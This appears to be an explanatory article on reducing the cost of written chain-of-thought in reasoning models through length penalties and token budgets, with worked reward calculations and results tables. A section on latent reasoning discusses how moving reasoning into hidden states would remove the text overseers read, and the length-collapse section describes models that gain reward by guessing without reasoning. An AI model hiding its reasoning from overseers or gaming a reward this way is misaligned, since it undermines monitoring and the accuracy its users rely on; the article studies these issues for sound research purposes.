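# Shortening text chain-of-thought through length penalties and token budgets

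## Why written reasoning costs money and time

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers call this text the chain-of-thought (CoT), and they call the CoT for a single problem a reasoning trace. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made the approach standard between late 2024 and early 2025. It greatly improved results in mathematics and programming, but it also made answers slower and more expensive, because a model may now write thousands of words before giving the answer.

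Developers can reduce the money and time spent on written reasoning by penalising length in training, capping the number of words, or teaching the model a terser style. They can also move the reasoning out of text and into the model's internal numbers, where people cannot read it. Safety researchers dislike that option because reading the reasoning is one of the better ways to catch a model misbehaving. Whether shorter text makes the move unnecessary depends partly on how much money and time written reasoning takes, and why.

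### Tokens, passes and serial steps

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces each new token with a forward pass. The tokens so far, converted to lists of numbers, go through a fixed stack of layers, which outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software uses those probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. Output is slower to produce than a prompt is to process, because each output token depends on the one before it, while the prompt's tokens already exist and the hardware can handle them together. Ma and Patterson explain this difference in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026).

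The fixed number of layers is also why intermediate steps help. In one pass, a model can perform only about as many sequential steps as it has layers. A problem that needs more steps requires further passes, and the written tokens carry the partial results between them. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer (the standard design for language models) of fixed depth and precision can solve only a narrow class of highly parallel problems if it must answer immediately. If it can first write T intermediate tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve.

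They also trained transformers on four synthetic tasks. One of them, modular addition, is easy to do in parallel. Theorists conjecture that the other three (composing permutations, squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating a logic circuit) must be done step by step. On these three tasks, models that wrote a chain-of-thought needed only a small number of layers to succeed, while models that didn't either needed very many layers or failed.

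*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that letting a transformer write a number of reasoning steps that grows with the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, while a number that grows in proportion to the length adds real power on sequential problems. Some of the length is therefore necessary, and no shortening method can remove it without losing some of that power. However, these theorems describe what a transformer could compute with the right weights, and they can't be used to calculate how many tokens an exam question needs.

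Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that, in an ordinary transformer, a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only through the written text. Long serial reasoning therefore has to pass through the text, which acts as working memory. This matters for oversight because people can usually read the reasoning there.

### What one trace costs to run

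Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, is old, but its dimensions are public. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) and *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) both use it for their calculations. It has 70 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Arithmetic accounts for little of the time it takes to generate a token. A model with 70 billion weights does about two operations per weight for each token, or 140 billion in all. An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly a quadrillion operations a second, so the arithmetic takes about 0.14 milliseconds.

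Before the chip can multiply by the weights, however, it has to fetch all 140 gigabytes of them from memory. At the H100's 3.35 terabytes a second, this takes about 42 milliseconds of one chip's memory time, some 300 times as long as the arithmetic. (One chip cannot hold 140 gigabytes, so several share the work.) Providers therefore batch many users' requests into the same pass, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each request. Singh calculates that arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights when the batch reaches about 295 requests.

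Batching does not help with the stored attention state. In each layer, the computation for a new token draws on every earlier token, and to avoid redoing old work the system keeps two sets of numbers for each of them, called keys and values. This store is the KV cache. Its size in bytes for a text of *s* tokens is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × *s* × bytes per number,

which for Llama 3 70B is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × *s* × 2, or 327,680 bytes for every token. At 8,000 tokens the cache holds 2.6 gigabytes, and at 128,000 tokens 42 gigabytes. Each user's cache is private, so nobody shares the cost of reading it. And the system reads all of it again for each new token, so the total reading over a trace of *n* tokens grows roughly as *n*²/2. Some newer designs store far fewer bytes per token, but the cache still grows in a straight line with length.

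*Gossamer* (2026), a proposal for compressing the cache, describes how the large caches from long traces also fill the chip's memory. Fewer requests then fit in a batch, so each one accounts for a larger share of the work of reading the model's weights.

A reasoning trace also makes the user wait longer. Ma and Patterson distinguish the time until the first visible token from the time until the last, and a trace adds to both because the user sees nothing useful until the reasoning ends. Adding chips helps only up to a point, since the chips must exchange results in every layer and each exchange takes a minimum time. Providers also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. In Erdil's model, Llama 3 70B on H100s reaches at most 189 tokens a second, even with speculative decoding and no limit on spending. At that speed,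 an 8,000-token trace would take 42 seconds.

Users see all this as a price per token and a speed. At $10 per million tokens and 50 tokens a second, for example, a trace of 8,000 tokens costs 8,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.08 and takes 8,000 / 50 = 160 seconds. Halving the trace halves both figures. The table lists these figures alongside the hardware quantities for Llama 3 70B, assuming a batch of 64 requests and a prompt short enough to ignore.

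| | 8,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Price to the user | $0.08 | $0.04 |
| Waiting time | 160 s | 80 s |
| Arithmetic on the weights (trillion operations) | 1,120 | 560 |
| Weight reading, one request's share | 17.5 TB | 8.8 TB |
| Cache reading | 10.5 TB | 2.6 TB |

The assumed price of $10 per million output tokens is what OpenAI charges for GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40. At Astra's price, the same trace would cost 40 cents.

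The simple estimate counts only reasoning tokens and excludes the prompt and the final answer. It also assigns every token the same cost, although halving the trace in the table cuts memory traffic by about 59%, because cache reading falls to a quarter. Providers mostly charge a flat price per token despite this difference, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists output at 1.5 times the normal rate once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. The same page lists half price for customers who can wait and double price for a fast mode, so customers can partly trade money for time.

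A price also includes a margin, but the developer chooses the architecture based on cost. The estimate also leaves out the cost of mistakes. If the 4-cent trace is right only half the time and the user reruns it until it is right, the expected bill is back at 8 cents.

### What training adds to the bill

Developers also pay for traces that no user ever sees, and where those come from depends on how they train the model.

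Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a fixed set of prompts paired with finished responses. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each next token of the response. For reasoning, the responses are worked solutions written by people or by another model, and the model learns their style and length as well as their content. The expense is modest because the text already exists and the hardware can process all its tokens in parallel.

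Reinforcement learning has the model generate its own training data. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the current model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at each problem. A reward function scores the attempts, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then starts on the next batch. When answers are checkable, the reward can come from a simple program that compares the final number with the known solution or runs the code against tests. A common variant, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the average reward for a problem's group of attempts from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. When all the attempts score the same, the model learns nothing from them, though the developer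 has paid for every token. A reward for correctness alone also doesn't penalise length. *Stop Overthinking* (Sui, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) points to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of R1, whose responses grew longer as its scores rose during training.

The model generates rollouts one token at a time, and a training step with 128 problems, 16 attempts at each and 8,000 tokens per attempt produces over 16 million tokens. Gholipour and colleagues collect earlier measurements in which rollouts took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time for a step. Their own tests found 49% on ordinary workloads and 58% with long chains-of-thought, so the share depends on the length of the output. In *TAILROLL* (2026), with a cap of 16,000 tokens on competition mathematics, rollouts took 1,946 of the 3,135 seconds in an average step before any acceleration. *SortedRL* (2026) cites 15 to 20 minutes for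 a single round of rollouts with a 32-billion-parameter model.

Long traces are a bigger problem in reinforcement learning than in ordinary use. If the update has to wait for every attempt to finish, the slowest traces determine how long the wait lasts, and the other chips sit idle. *TAILROLL* cut rollout time by a third by targeting these slow traces. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) estimates that, for long traces, the computing needed for generation grows with the square of the rollout's length.

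### Overthinking

Many tokens in a reasoning trace are unnecessary. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) used "overthinking" to mean spending excessive computation on simple problems for minimal benefit. When asked for the sum of 2 and 3, the reasoning models of the time used on average 1,953% more tokens than conventional models. One response from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, was 901 tokens long and contained 13 separate solutions, the first of which reached the right answer after 39 tokens.

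To see how general this was, the researchers split the responses of QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 into successive solutions on three sets of mathematics problems. When a response contained the correct answer, the first solution already had it in more than 92% of cases. The waste was worst on the easiest set, primary-school word problems, where QwQ averaged 742 tokens and 96.9% accuracy, against 213 tokens and 96.3% for a conventional model from the same family. The accuracy gain was larger on competition problems, where QwQ averaged 2,408 tokens and 93.0%, against 593 tokens and 86.8% for the conventional model.

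Those models are now two years old, but the problem persists. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, tested six open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. They sampled 16 traces for each question, cut each trace at points about 256 tokens apart on average, and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. They then found each trace's earliest cut with the highest accuracy. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after that cut, and accuracy was 9.03 percentage points lower at the end of the trace than at the cut. The average full trace was 8,281 tokens long, close to the worked example above, so at those prices roughly five of the eight cents would be spent on text after the best stopping point.

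That is an upper limit, and the achievable savings are probably well below it. Guan and colleagues chose each cut with hindsight, which no model has while it is writing, and the best of many noisy estimates will look better than it really is. This probably explains part of the accuracy drop, which was largest (17 points) on the science questions. These are multiple choice, so a model that ends up wrong may well have picked the right option by luck at an earlier cut. The token share is better supported. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) counts only the tokens written after a model has settled on its final answer, right or wrong, and these still make up 41–52% of reasoning tokens across five models.

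### Latent reasoning and the cost motive

Latent reasoning is intermediate computation that a model carries in its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers, instead of in written tokens. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, while a hidden state holds thousands of numbers. Some designs feed the hidden state back in as the next input. Others, called recurrent-depth models or looped transformers, run the same layers several times for each token, which gives the model more serial steps before it has to write anything. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes a report that OpenAI used this second technique in GPT-6 Astra, and says its commercial appeal is more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. Korbak and colleagues warn that models that use latent reasoning might not need to put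 any of their thoughts into words, which would leave overseers with nothing to read.

The cost motive is the incentive to replace written reasoning with another medium that gives the same results for less money or time. The argument for replacing it on these grounds needs four premises.

1. Written reasoning is expensive enough, in serving, waiting or training, that a developer would redesign a model to reduce the expense. Cheaper chips and better serving software could make this false without anyone shortening a trace.
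2. Latent reasoning reaches the same accuracy for less, counting the extra passes through looped layers and whatever it adds to the cost of training.
3. Shortened text cannot close the gap. The fair rival to latent reasoning is the shortest trace that keeps the accuracy, and the overthinking results suggest that this is well below what models write by default. The theory of serial computation suggests that on hard problems it is also well above zero.
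4. The saving that remains is worth more to the developer than what goes with the text, including the ability to read the reasoning when something goes wrong.

If all four premises hold, a cost-conscious developer has a reason to move reasoning into hidden states. Shortening methods mainly affect premise 3, and also premise 1 if they make traces so cheap that nobody minds paying for them. They do much less to deter a developer who wants hidden-state reasoning because it solves problems that text of any length does not.

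## Length penalties in reinforcement learning

A length penalty is a term in the training reward that lowers the score of longer responses. Developers of reasoning models already use reinforcement learning, and adding a penalty takes a few lines of code, so it is one of the easiest ways to find out how much the text can shrink before accuracy suffers. Training the model to remove only the text it doesn't need is harder, because the simplest penalties depend on just the final answer and the token count.

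### One training step

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the same mathematics problem. Three are correct, after 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, and one is wrong after 2,000. If the reward depends only on correctness, each correct attempt scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0. The training program subtracts the group's average, 0.75, from each score to get the attempt's advantage, which is +0.25 for each correct attempt and −0.75 for the wrong one. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Only differences within the group matter, so adding the same bonus to all four scores would change nothing.

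Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, published one of the earliest length rewards for a reasoning model. (Kimi is the model family of the Chinese company Moonshot AI.) For each attempt, the program computes

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest),

where "shortest" and "longest" are the extremes of the group. The result runs from +0.5 for the shortest attempt to −0.5 for the longest. A correct attempt receives λ as its length reward. A wrong attempt receives λ only if it is negative, and otherwise 0, so a quick wrong answer earns no bonus.

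In the example, λ is 0.5, 0.25, 0 and −0.5 for the four attempts. If correctness and length have equal weight, the total scores are 1.5, 0, 1 and 0.5. The average is still 0.75, so the 5,000-token attempt now has an advantage of −0.25. The update makes that attempt less likely, though it is correct, because it was long.

When every attempt is correct, the Kimi rule still spreads the scores from 1.5 down to 0.5, so the model keeps learning to shorten its answers on problems it has mastered. If every attempt is wrong, the scores run from 0 down to −0.5, and the model can learn only to give shorter wrong answers. Because the rule uses relative lengths, a group of attempts ranging from 1,000 to 1,040 tokens gets the same spread of scores as one ranging from 1,000 to 5,000. If length counted more than twice as much as correctness, the longest correct attempt would score below a short wrong one.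 The Kimi Team trained without the length reward at first and added it later, since it can slow early learning.

These length penalties depend on groups containing correct attempts of different lengths, and they usually do. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Exploiting the Inherent Efficiency within Large Reasoning Models*, sampled eight responses to each of 7,500 competition problems from seven open models. The shortest correct response was often less than half as long as the longest. On the hardest problems, one 7-billion-parameter model's shortest responses averaged about 3,000 tokens and its longest over 6,000. The long solutions contained the word "wait" 33.7 times on average and the short ones 10.9 times. The difference in length doesn't fully explain this drop, so the short versions probably skip rounds of self-checking. Eight random draws will always vary somewhat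 in length, so the gap doesn't show that the model could write the short version every time, but a length penalty can work even if the short version appears only occasionally.

### A gentler rule, and a trap

A month after the Kimi report, Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, proposed a reward in which wrong attempts score 0 at any length and a correct attempt scores

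1 − α × σ((length − mean) / standard deviation).

The mean and standard deviation are those of the correct attempts at the same problem. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because α is below 1, a correct attempt of any length earns a higher reward than a wrong one.

The table applies the rules to the four attempts. Each cell gives the score, with its difference from the group average in brackets.

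| Attempt | Correctness only | Kimi Team, equal weights | Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1 (+0.25) | 1.5 (+0.75) | 0.95 (+0.28) |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 (−0.75) | 0 (−0.75) | 0 (−0.68) |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 1 (+0.25) | 1 (+0.25) | 0.90 (+0.23) |
| Correct, 5,000 tokens | 1 (+0.25) | 0.5 (−0.25) | 0.85 (+0.17) |

(Arora and Zanette actually compare each attempt with the average of the other attempts. In a group of four this multiplies every difference by 4/3 and changes nothing else.)

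With the gentler rule, the update still makes the 5,000-token solution more likely, but by less than it does the shorter ones. A long correct answer earns a below-average reward only when the model solves the problem nearly every time, so the rule encourages shorter answers mostly on easy problems.

Arora and Zanette also proved that, in an idealised setting, the model that maximises this reward is as accurate as one that maximises correctness alone. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers and can produce a correct answer to every problem. Real training stops well short of that maximum, so accuracy can still fall.

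Accuracy fell slightly in their experiments. They trained two sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a set of small models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces. Training ran for 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems and took about 20 hours on four or eight chips. With α = 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, shortened from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by about 1%. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder competition with 30 questions, α = 0.2 shortened its responses from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and lowered accuracy by 2%.

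However, the penalty did not cause all of that reduction, because responses also got shorter with α = 0, which is ordinary reinforcement learning for correctness. Compared with that run, α = 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on primary-school word problems but only 22% fewer on AIME. Traces are longest on hard problems, so a penalty that works mainly on easy ones would cut total token use across a mix of the two by less than 77%.

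Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, turned out to be a trap. Take a problem that the model always gets right. All the scores lie between 1 − α and 1. If they are evenly spread, their average is 1 − α/2 and their standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest attempt's advantage after the division is

(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73.

The α has cancelled out, so on problems like this, lowering it from 0.4 to 0.01 doesn't reduce the pressure to shorten. When Arora and Zanette tried the division, length fell rapidly and accuracy also fell, so they left the division out.

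### How the loss formula lengthens wrong answers

Responses can also grow because of the loss, the formula that turns advantages into changes to the weights. GRPO averages the update over the tokens of each attempt, so it divides by the attempt's length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this pushes the model towards shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. A wrong attempt with an advantage of −0.75 contributes −0.75/2,000 per token if it is 2,000 tokens long, but −0.75/8,000 if it is 8,000 tokens long, so each token of the longer attempt is discouraged only a quarter as much. Among correct attempts, shorter ones get a larger positive push per token. On hard problems, where most attempts fail, the net effect should be longer responses.

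Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to problems that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. In both runs responses got longer as the reward rose, so not all of the growth was an artefact. But with GRPO, responses kept growing when the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited that growth. On five mathematics tests, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate.

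The corrected loss shortens responses because it no longer weakens the penalty for long incorrect ones, though it has no built-in preference for short text. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source implementations they checked of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula doesn't include it. This division therefore probably caused some of the growth in traces that people in early 2025 interpreted as a sign of deeper thought.

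*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training only on correct attempts with training only on wrong ones, then repeated the comparison with the corrected loss. Accuracy followed the same pattern both times, which offers some further support for the idea that the bias mainly affects length.

If the comparison model was trained with plain GRPO, a corrected loss alone might have produced some of the reported reduction in length attributed to the penalty.

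### Fitting the penalty to the problem

A fixed penalty applies the same pressure to simple sums and olympiad problems, although olympiad problems need more steps. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) introduced the Adaptive Length Penalty, which estimates a problem's difficulty from the share of rollouts that solve it and penalizes length more heavily on problems the model solves more often. The estimate needs no extra compute, because training already generates the rollouts, and it changes as the model improves. It can still mislead, because a model may also fail when it lacks a fact or the answer key is wrong, and extra tokens help with neither.

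A budget can adapt in a similar way. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, set the budget for each problem at the median length of the correct attempts in its group. Hard problems tend to have longer correct solutions, so they get bigger budgets, and the budgets tighten as the model learns to be brief. An attempt that is correct and shorter than the budget scores

min(1, cos(π × length / (2 × budget)) + 0.8),

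and every other attempt scores 0. In the four-attempt example the budget is 3,000 tokens. The 1,000-token attempt scores 1 and the other three score 0, so the update discourages the correct answer of 5,000 tokens exactly as much as the wrong one.

With these numbers, the cosine score drops abruptly at the budget, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as a soft landing. The score stays at 1 until an attempt reaches about 87% of the budget, declines to 0.8 just below the budget and then drops to 0. On hard problems, if only one attempt in the group is correct, the budget equals that attempt's length. The attempt isn't shorter than the budget, so it scores 0 like the rest. As the formula stands, the model learns nothing from a problem it solves once in ten tries, although a plain correctness reward would strongly reinforce that rare success.

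Neither quirk seems to have done much harm over a short run. The researchers trained three Qwen3.5 models on 6,500 mathematics problems, with ten attempts at each, and the best balance of accuracy and length came after 16 to 24 steps. Responses were 46% shorter on the smallest model, with 9 billion parameters, and 19% shorter on the largest, with 122 billion. Average accuracy over five tests fell by at most 0.7 percentage points, although the middle model, with 35 billion parameters, dropped from 89.6% to 86.5% on AIME 2025. Responses also became shorter in subjects outside the training data. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the smallest model used 61% fewer tokens and lost 0.3 points.

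The same experiments included ThinkPrune, which trains with progressively tighter token limits. It shortened the smallest model's responses by 64% but lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, so shortening seems to start reducing accuracy substantially somewhere between those two levels of compression.

### Penalising parts of a trace

The methods described so far give each attempt one score for its whole text. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) call this an outcome-level reward in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. Step-level rewards score successive stretches of a trace separately, and token-level rewards can give every token its own score. In principle, these finer rewards can penalise repeated checks of a decisive calculation without penalising the calculation itself.

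*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called SWAP. SWAP cuts a trace into chunks of roughly equal length and, after each chunk, calculates the probability that the model would give the correct answer if it had to answer at that point. The chunk's gain is the rise in the logarithm of that probability. Most chunks in the examined traces contributed little or nothing, and only 4% had a large gain.

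The target length is again the median of the correct attempts. A longer trace incurs a total penalty of

strength × (length − target) / target.

In the example, the 5,000-token attempt is two-thirds over its 3,000-token target, so its penalty is 0.67 times the chosen strength. SWAP then divides the penalty among the chunks in proportion to exp(−gain/τ), where τ controls how uneven the split is. With τ = 1 and two chunks with gains of 2 and 0, the chunk with no gain receives 88% of the penalty. Each chunk also receives a reward if it raises the probability above its previous best. The step scores affect only attempts whose final answer is correct.

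SWAP shortened the responses of the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen by 56.3% and raised its accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, averaged over six tests of mathematics, science and programming. It shortened the 7-billion-parameter version's responses by 50.0% and raised its accuracy by 1.7 points.

These figures are impressive, but the choice of starting models makes the gains look larger. DeepSeek had made both models by fine-tuning alone, and Arora and Zanette found that reinforcement learning for correctness already shortens their responses. Other models trained to give shorter responses are a fairer comparison. The most accurate of these at 7 billion parameters, LASER-D, averaged 58.8% accuracy with 7,565 tokens, while SWAP averaged 59.5% with 5,872, about 22% fewer tokens.

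*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) uses a simpler test for waste and penalises any text after the first correct answer. The penalty is that text's share of the whole trace, or zero if the final answer is wrong. QwQ's 901-token response to 2 + 3 reached the right answer after 39 tokens, so its penalty would be 862/901, or 0.96, which would remove nearly all of its reward of 1. The penalty does not apply to correcting an earlier wrong answer, but it does apply to a check that confirms a right one. The model cannot predict with certainty which of these a check will turn out to be, so training can only teach it to estimate when a check is likely to find an error.

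The method cut the responses of Qwen3-8B by 28% and those of Qwen3-32B by 40% across seven tests that included mathematics, science, code, question answering and long documents. Accuracy fell by 1.2 and 2.6 points, respectively. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on tidier traces, but the penalty accounted for most of the reduction in length. The penalty alone shortened Qwen3-8B's responses from 8,295 tokens to 6,303, and both stages together shortened them to 5,918.

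The same study also trained the 8-billion-parameter model with a Kimi-style penalty and graded it with a score that credits only accuracy achieved within limited token counts. Compared with the original model, this version gained 10 points on MATH-500 but lost 15 on AIME 2025 and 11 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This is roughly what one would expect from a rule that penalizes length as strongly on difficult problems as on easy ones, although the same version gained 9 points on AIME 2024.

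A length penalty can depend on a token's purpose as well as its position. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026) builds on DECS, a method that already penalises tokens beyond the necessary part of a solution. It adds a small text classifier that labels each chunk as setting up the reasoning, carrying out a calculation or revising the approach, and a chunk can have more than one label. The penalty is 10% lighter on chunks that only set up the reasoning and 10% heavier on chunks that repeat an earlier sentence word for word.

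On 1,379 questions in mathematics and science, this shortened the responses of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 3.1% compared with DECS and left single-attempt accuracy at 62.07%. The share of questions that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 86.1% to 87.7%. Penalising repetition alone had almost no effect, so the labels seem to contribute something. But a large effect would have been surprising, because the underlying DECS penalty is at most a tenth of the reward for a correct answer, and adjusting it by 10% changes a token's reward by at most a hundredth of the reward for a correct answer.

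The next table gives the average results. The compression ratio is the length after training divided by the length before. For phase-conditioned shaping, "before" refers to the model already trained with DECS.

| Method | Model | Tokens | Compression ratio | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMPO (Zheng and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-9B | 23,065 → 12,447 | 0.54 | 82.8 → 82.8 |
| | Qwen3.5-35B | 16,863 → 9,698 | 0.58 | 86.2 → 85.5 |
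| | Qwen3.5-122B | 13,880 → 11,187 | 0.81 | 88.2 → 88.1 |
| SWAP (Li and colleagues) | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9,988 → 4,367 | 0.44 | 42.2 → 46.5 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11,733 → 5,872 | 0.50 | 57.8 → 59.5 |
| *Correct, Concise and Complete* | Qwen3-8B | 8,298 → 5,918 | 0.71 | 69.9 → 68.7 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 7,294 → 4,372 | 0.60 | 74.8 → 72.2 |
| Phase-conditioned shaping (Chen and colleagues) | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 7,188 → 6,963 | 0.97 | 62.1 → 62.1 |

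The rows come from different tests, so accuracies are comparable only within a row. Excluding the last row, most ratios are between 0.5 and 0.7. At $10 per million tokens, ratios in that range would reduce the cost of the 8-cent trace to between 4 and 5.6 cents.

The savings on the largest commercial models are hard to predict. HMPO saved least on its biggest model, which already wrote the shortest responses, while *Correct, Concise and Complete* saved more on its 32-billion-parameter model than on its 8-billion one. A developer that has already trained its model for brevity will have less left to remove. But testing these methods on a model should take little training, since they needed at most about a hundred steps.

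### Length collapse

Length penalties sometimes shorten responses too much. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "length collapse" for training in which responses shrink drastically while the reward keeps rising. It distinguishes this from "training collapse", in which length and reward both fall.

Their starkest case was Llama 3.1 8B, a conventional model from Meta that they first fine-tuned on worked solutions. After reinforcement learning for correctness alone, it averaged 697 tokens and 15.9% accuracy on five tests. Adding a length bonus that follows a cosine curve cut these averages to 9.1 tokens and 9.5%. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 28.8% to 10.0%. On GPQA-Diamond, where each question has four options, the model used about seven tokens per answer and scored 25.8%, roughly what guessing would achieve. The Kimi reward had a milder effect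 on the same model, which averaged 97.5 tokens and 13.3% accuracy.

The reward can rise during such a collapse because it is a sum, and the growing bonus for shorter responses can outweigh the loss of correct answers. Wang and colleagues also think the model learns to recall final answers by rote. They show a cosine-trained model solving a simple inequality by writing only the solution. A bare answer is arguably efficient on a problem that easy, but leaving out the steps does damage on harder problems, where the model needed them. It also leaves an overseer no reasoning to read.

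Weak models are probably more prone to this, because a model that solves one problem in six will often fail all its attempts at a problem. The correctness scores then cancel out, and the update depends only on any preference for shorter wrong answers, such as the one in the Kimi rule.

Training collapsed when Wang and colleagues applied the Adaptive Length Penalty to Qwen2.5-7B, even though *Just Enough Thinking* had reported that the method worked across easy and hard problem sets. The results may differ because the models in the collapse experiments wrote only about 600 to 750 tokens per response after ordinary reinforcement learning, so they had far less to trim than a reasoning model that writes 8,000.

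Their remedy replaces the token count with a judgement of the text. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to rate a solution's conciseness from 0.1 to 1, based on repetition and irrelevant steps as well as length. The reward is

correct × [1 + α × conciseness × (s + d)],

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The term s shrinks from 1 to 0.37 over the course of training, which weakens the length pressure. The term d is *e* raised to the share of correct attempts in the group, so it runs from 1 on problems the model never solves to 2.72 on those it always solves. Because of the multiplication, a wrong answer earns nothing for being short. When the researchers added the conciseness score to the correctness reward instead, the correctness reward on held-out problems dropped by 9.8%.

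On Qwen2.5-7B, responses shortened from 745 to 597 tokens and average accuracy rose from 39.3% to 42.5%. The 8.1% improvement reported in the abstract is the relative change in accuracy. The evidence for an accuracy gain is weak, because about 2.5 of the 3.2 points come from five extra correct answers on a 40-question test. The evidence for shorter responses is stronger, because responses were shorter on all five tests and the Llama model trained this way kept a working length of 425 tokens.

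Other remedies control the strength of the penalty. *LEASH*, by Li, Ma and colleagues, treats length as a constraint and adjusts the penalty during training, so that it can increase when responses exceed the target and decrease when they don't. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes Short-RL, which penalises only correct answers, or switches the penalty off when accuracy in the current batch drops. This accuracy check directly targets the symptom of a length collapse, in which the total reward still looks good and only the accuracy reveals the problem.

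Making the length reward depend on correctness has become the usual precaution, and Arora and Zanette's rule, HMPO and SWAP all do it in some form, but it doesn't cover every case. When all the attempts in a group are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation can turn a tiny penalty into a large one, as it did in Arora and Zanette's test. The precaution also doesn't help when the model can guess. On a question with four options, a model that guesses without reasoning is right a quarter of the time, and each correct guess earns the full reward for brevity.

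## Token budgets set in training or at the time of use

A length penalty makes a model's traces shorter on average, but a customer still doesn't know how long the next one will be. A token budget sets a limit or a target in advance. Software outside the model can enforce a limit by stopping generation when the trace reaches it. Developers can instead train the model to keep to a length stated in the prompt. Many commercial products offer looser control through a few effort levels, leaving the model to determine how many tokens to use on each problem.

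### Stopping the text from outside

Budget forcing ends or prolongs a trace during generation by inserting text. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with a model called s1-32B. A reasoning model writes a special marker when it finishes reasoning, then answers. To shorten a trace, the software inserts that marker at the token limit, sometimes followed by the words "Final Answer:", and the model answers with what it has worked out so far. To lengthen a trace, the software blocks the marker and inserts "Wait" instead. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop, but after the inserted "Wait" it reread the question and found three.

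To train the model, the researchers collected 59,029 questions, with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, and narrowed them down to 1,000. They mostly kept questions that two conventional Qwen models had answered incorrectly, spread them over 50 subject areas and favoured those with long traces. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 chips. Only 53.6% of the example solutions were correct, which the researchers accepted because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. Training on all 59,000 examples took over 50 times as much computing and gave similar scores.

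Their most detailed test of hard limits used a variant of the model they had also trained on instructions such as "Think for up to 2048 tokens". The table gives this variant's results on the 30 AIME 2024 questions, first with the instruction alone and then with budget forcing added.

| Stated limit | Tokens used, instruction only | Accuracy (%) | Tokens used, with forced stop | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
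| 1,024 | 7,939 | 26.7 | 1,024 | 3.3 |
| 2,048 | 7,158 | 30.0 | 2,048 | 30.0 |
| 4,096 | 8,263 | 33.3 | 4,031 | 33.3 |
| 8,192 | 7,108 | 33.3 | 5,664 | 33.3 |
| 16,384 | 7,500 | 40.0 | 6,330 | 40.0 |

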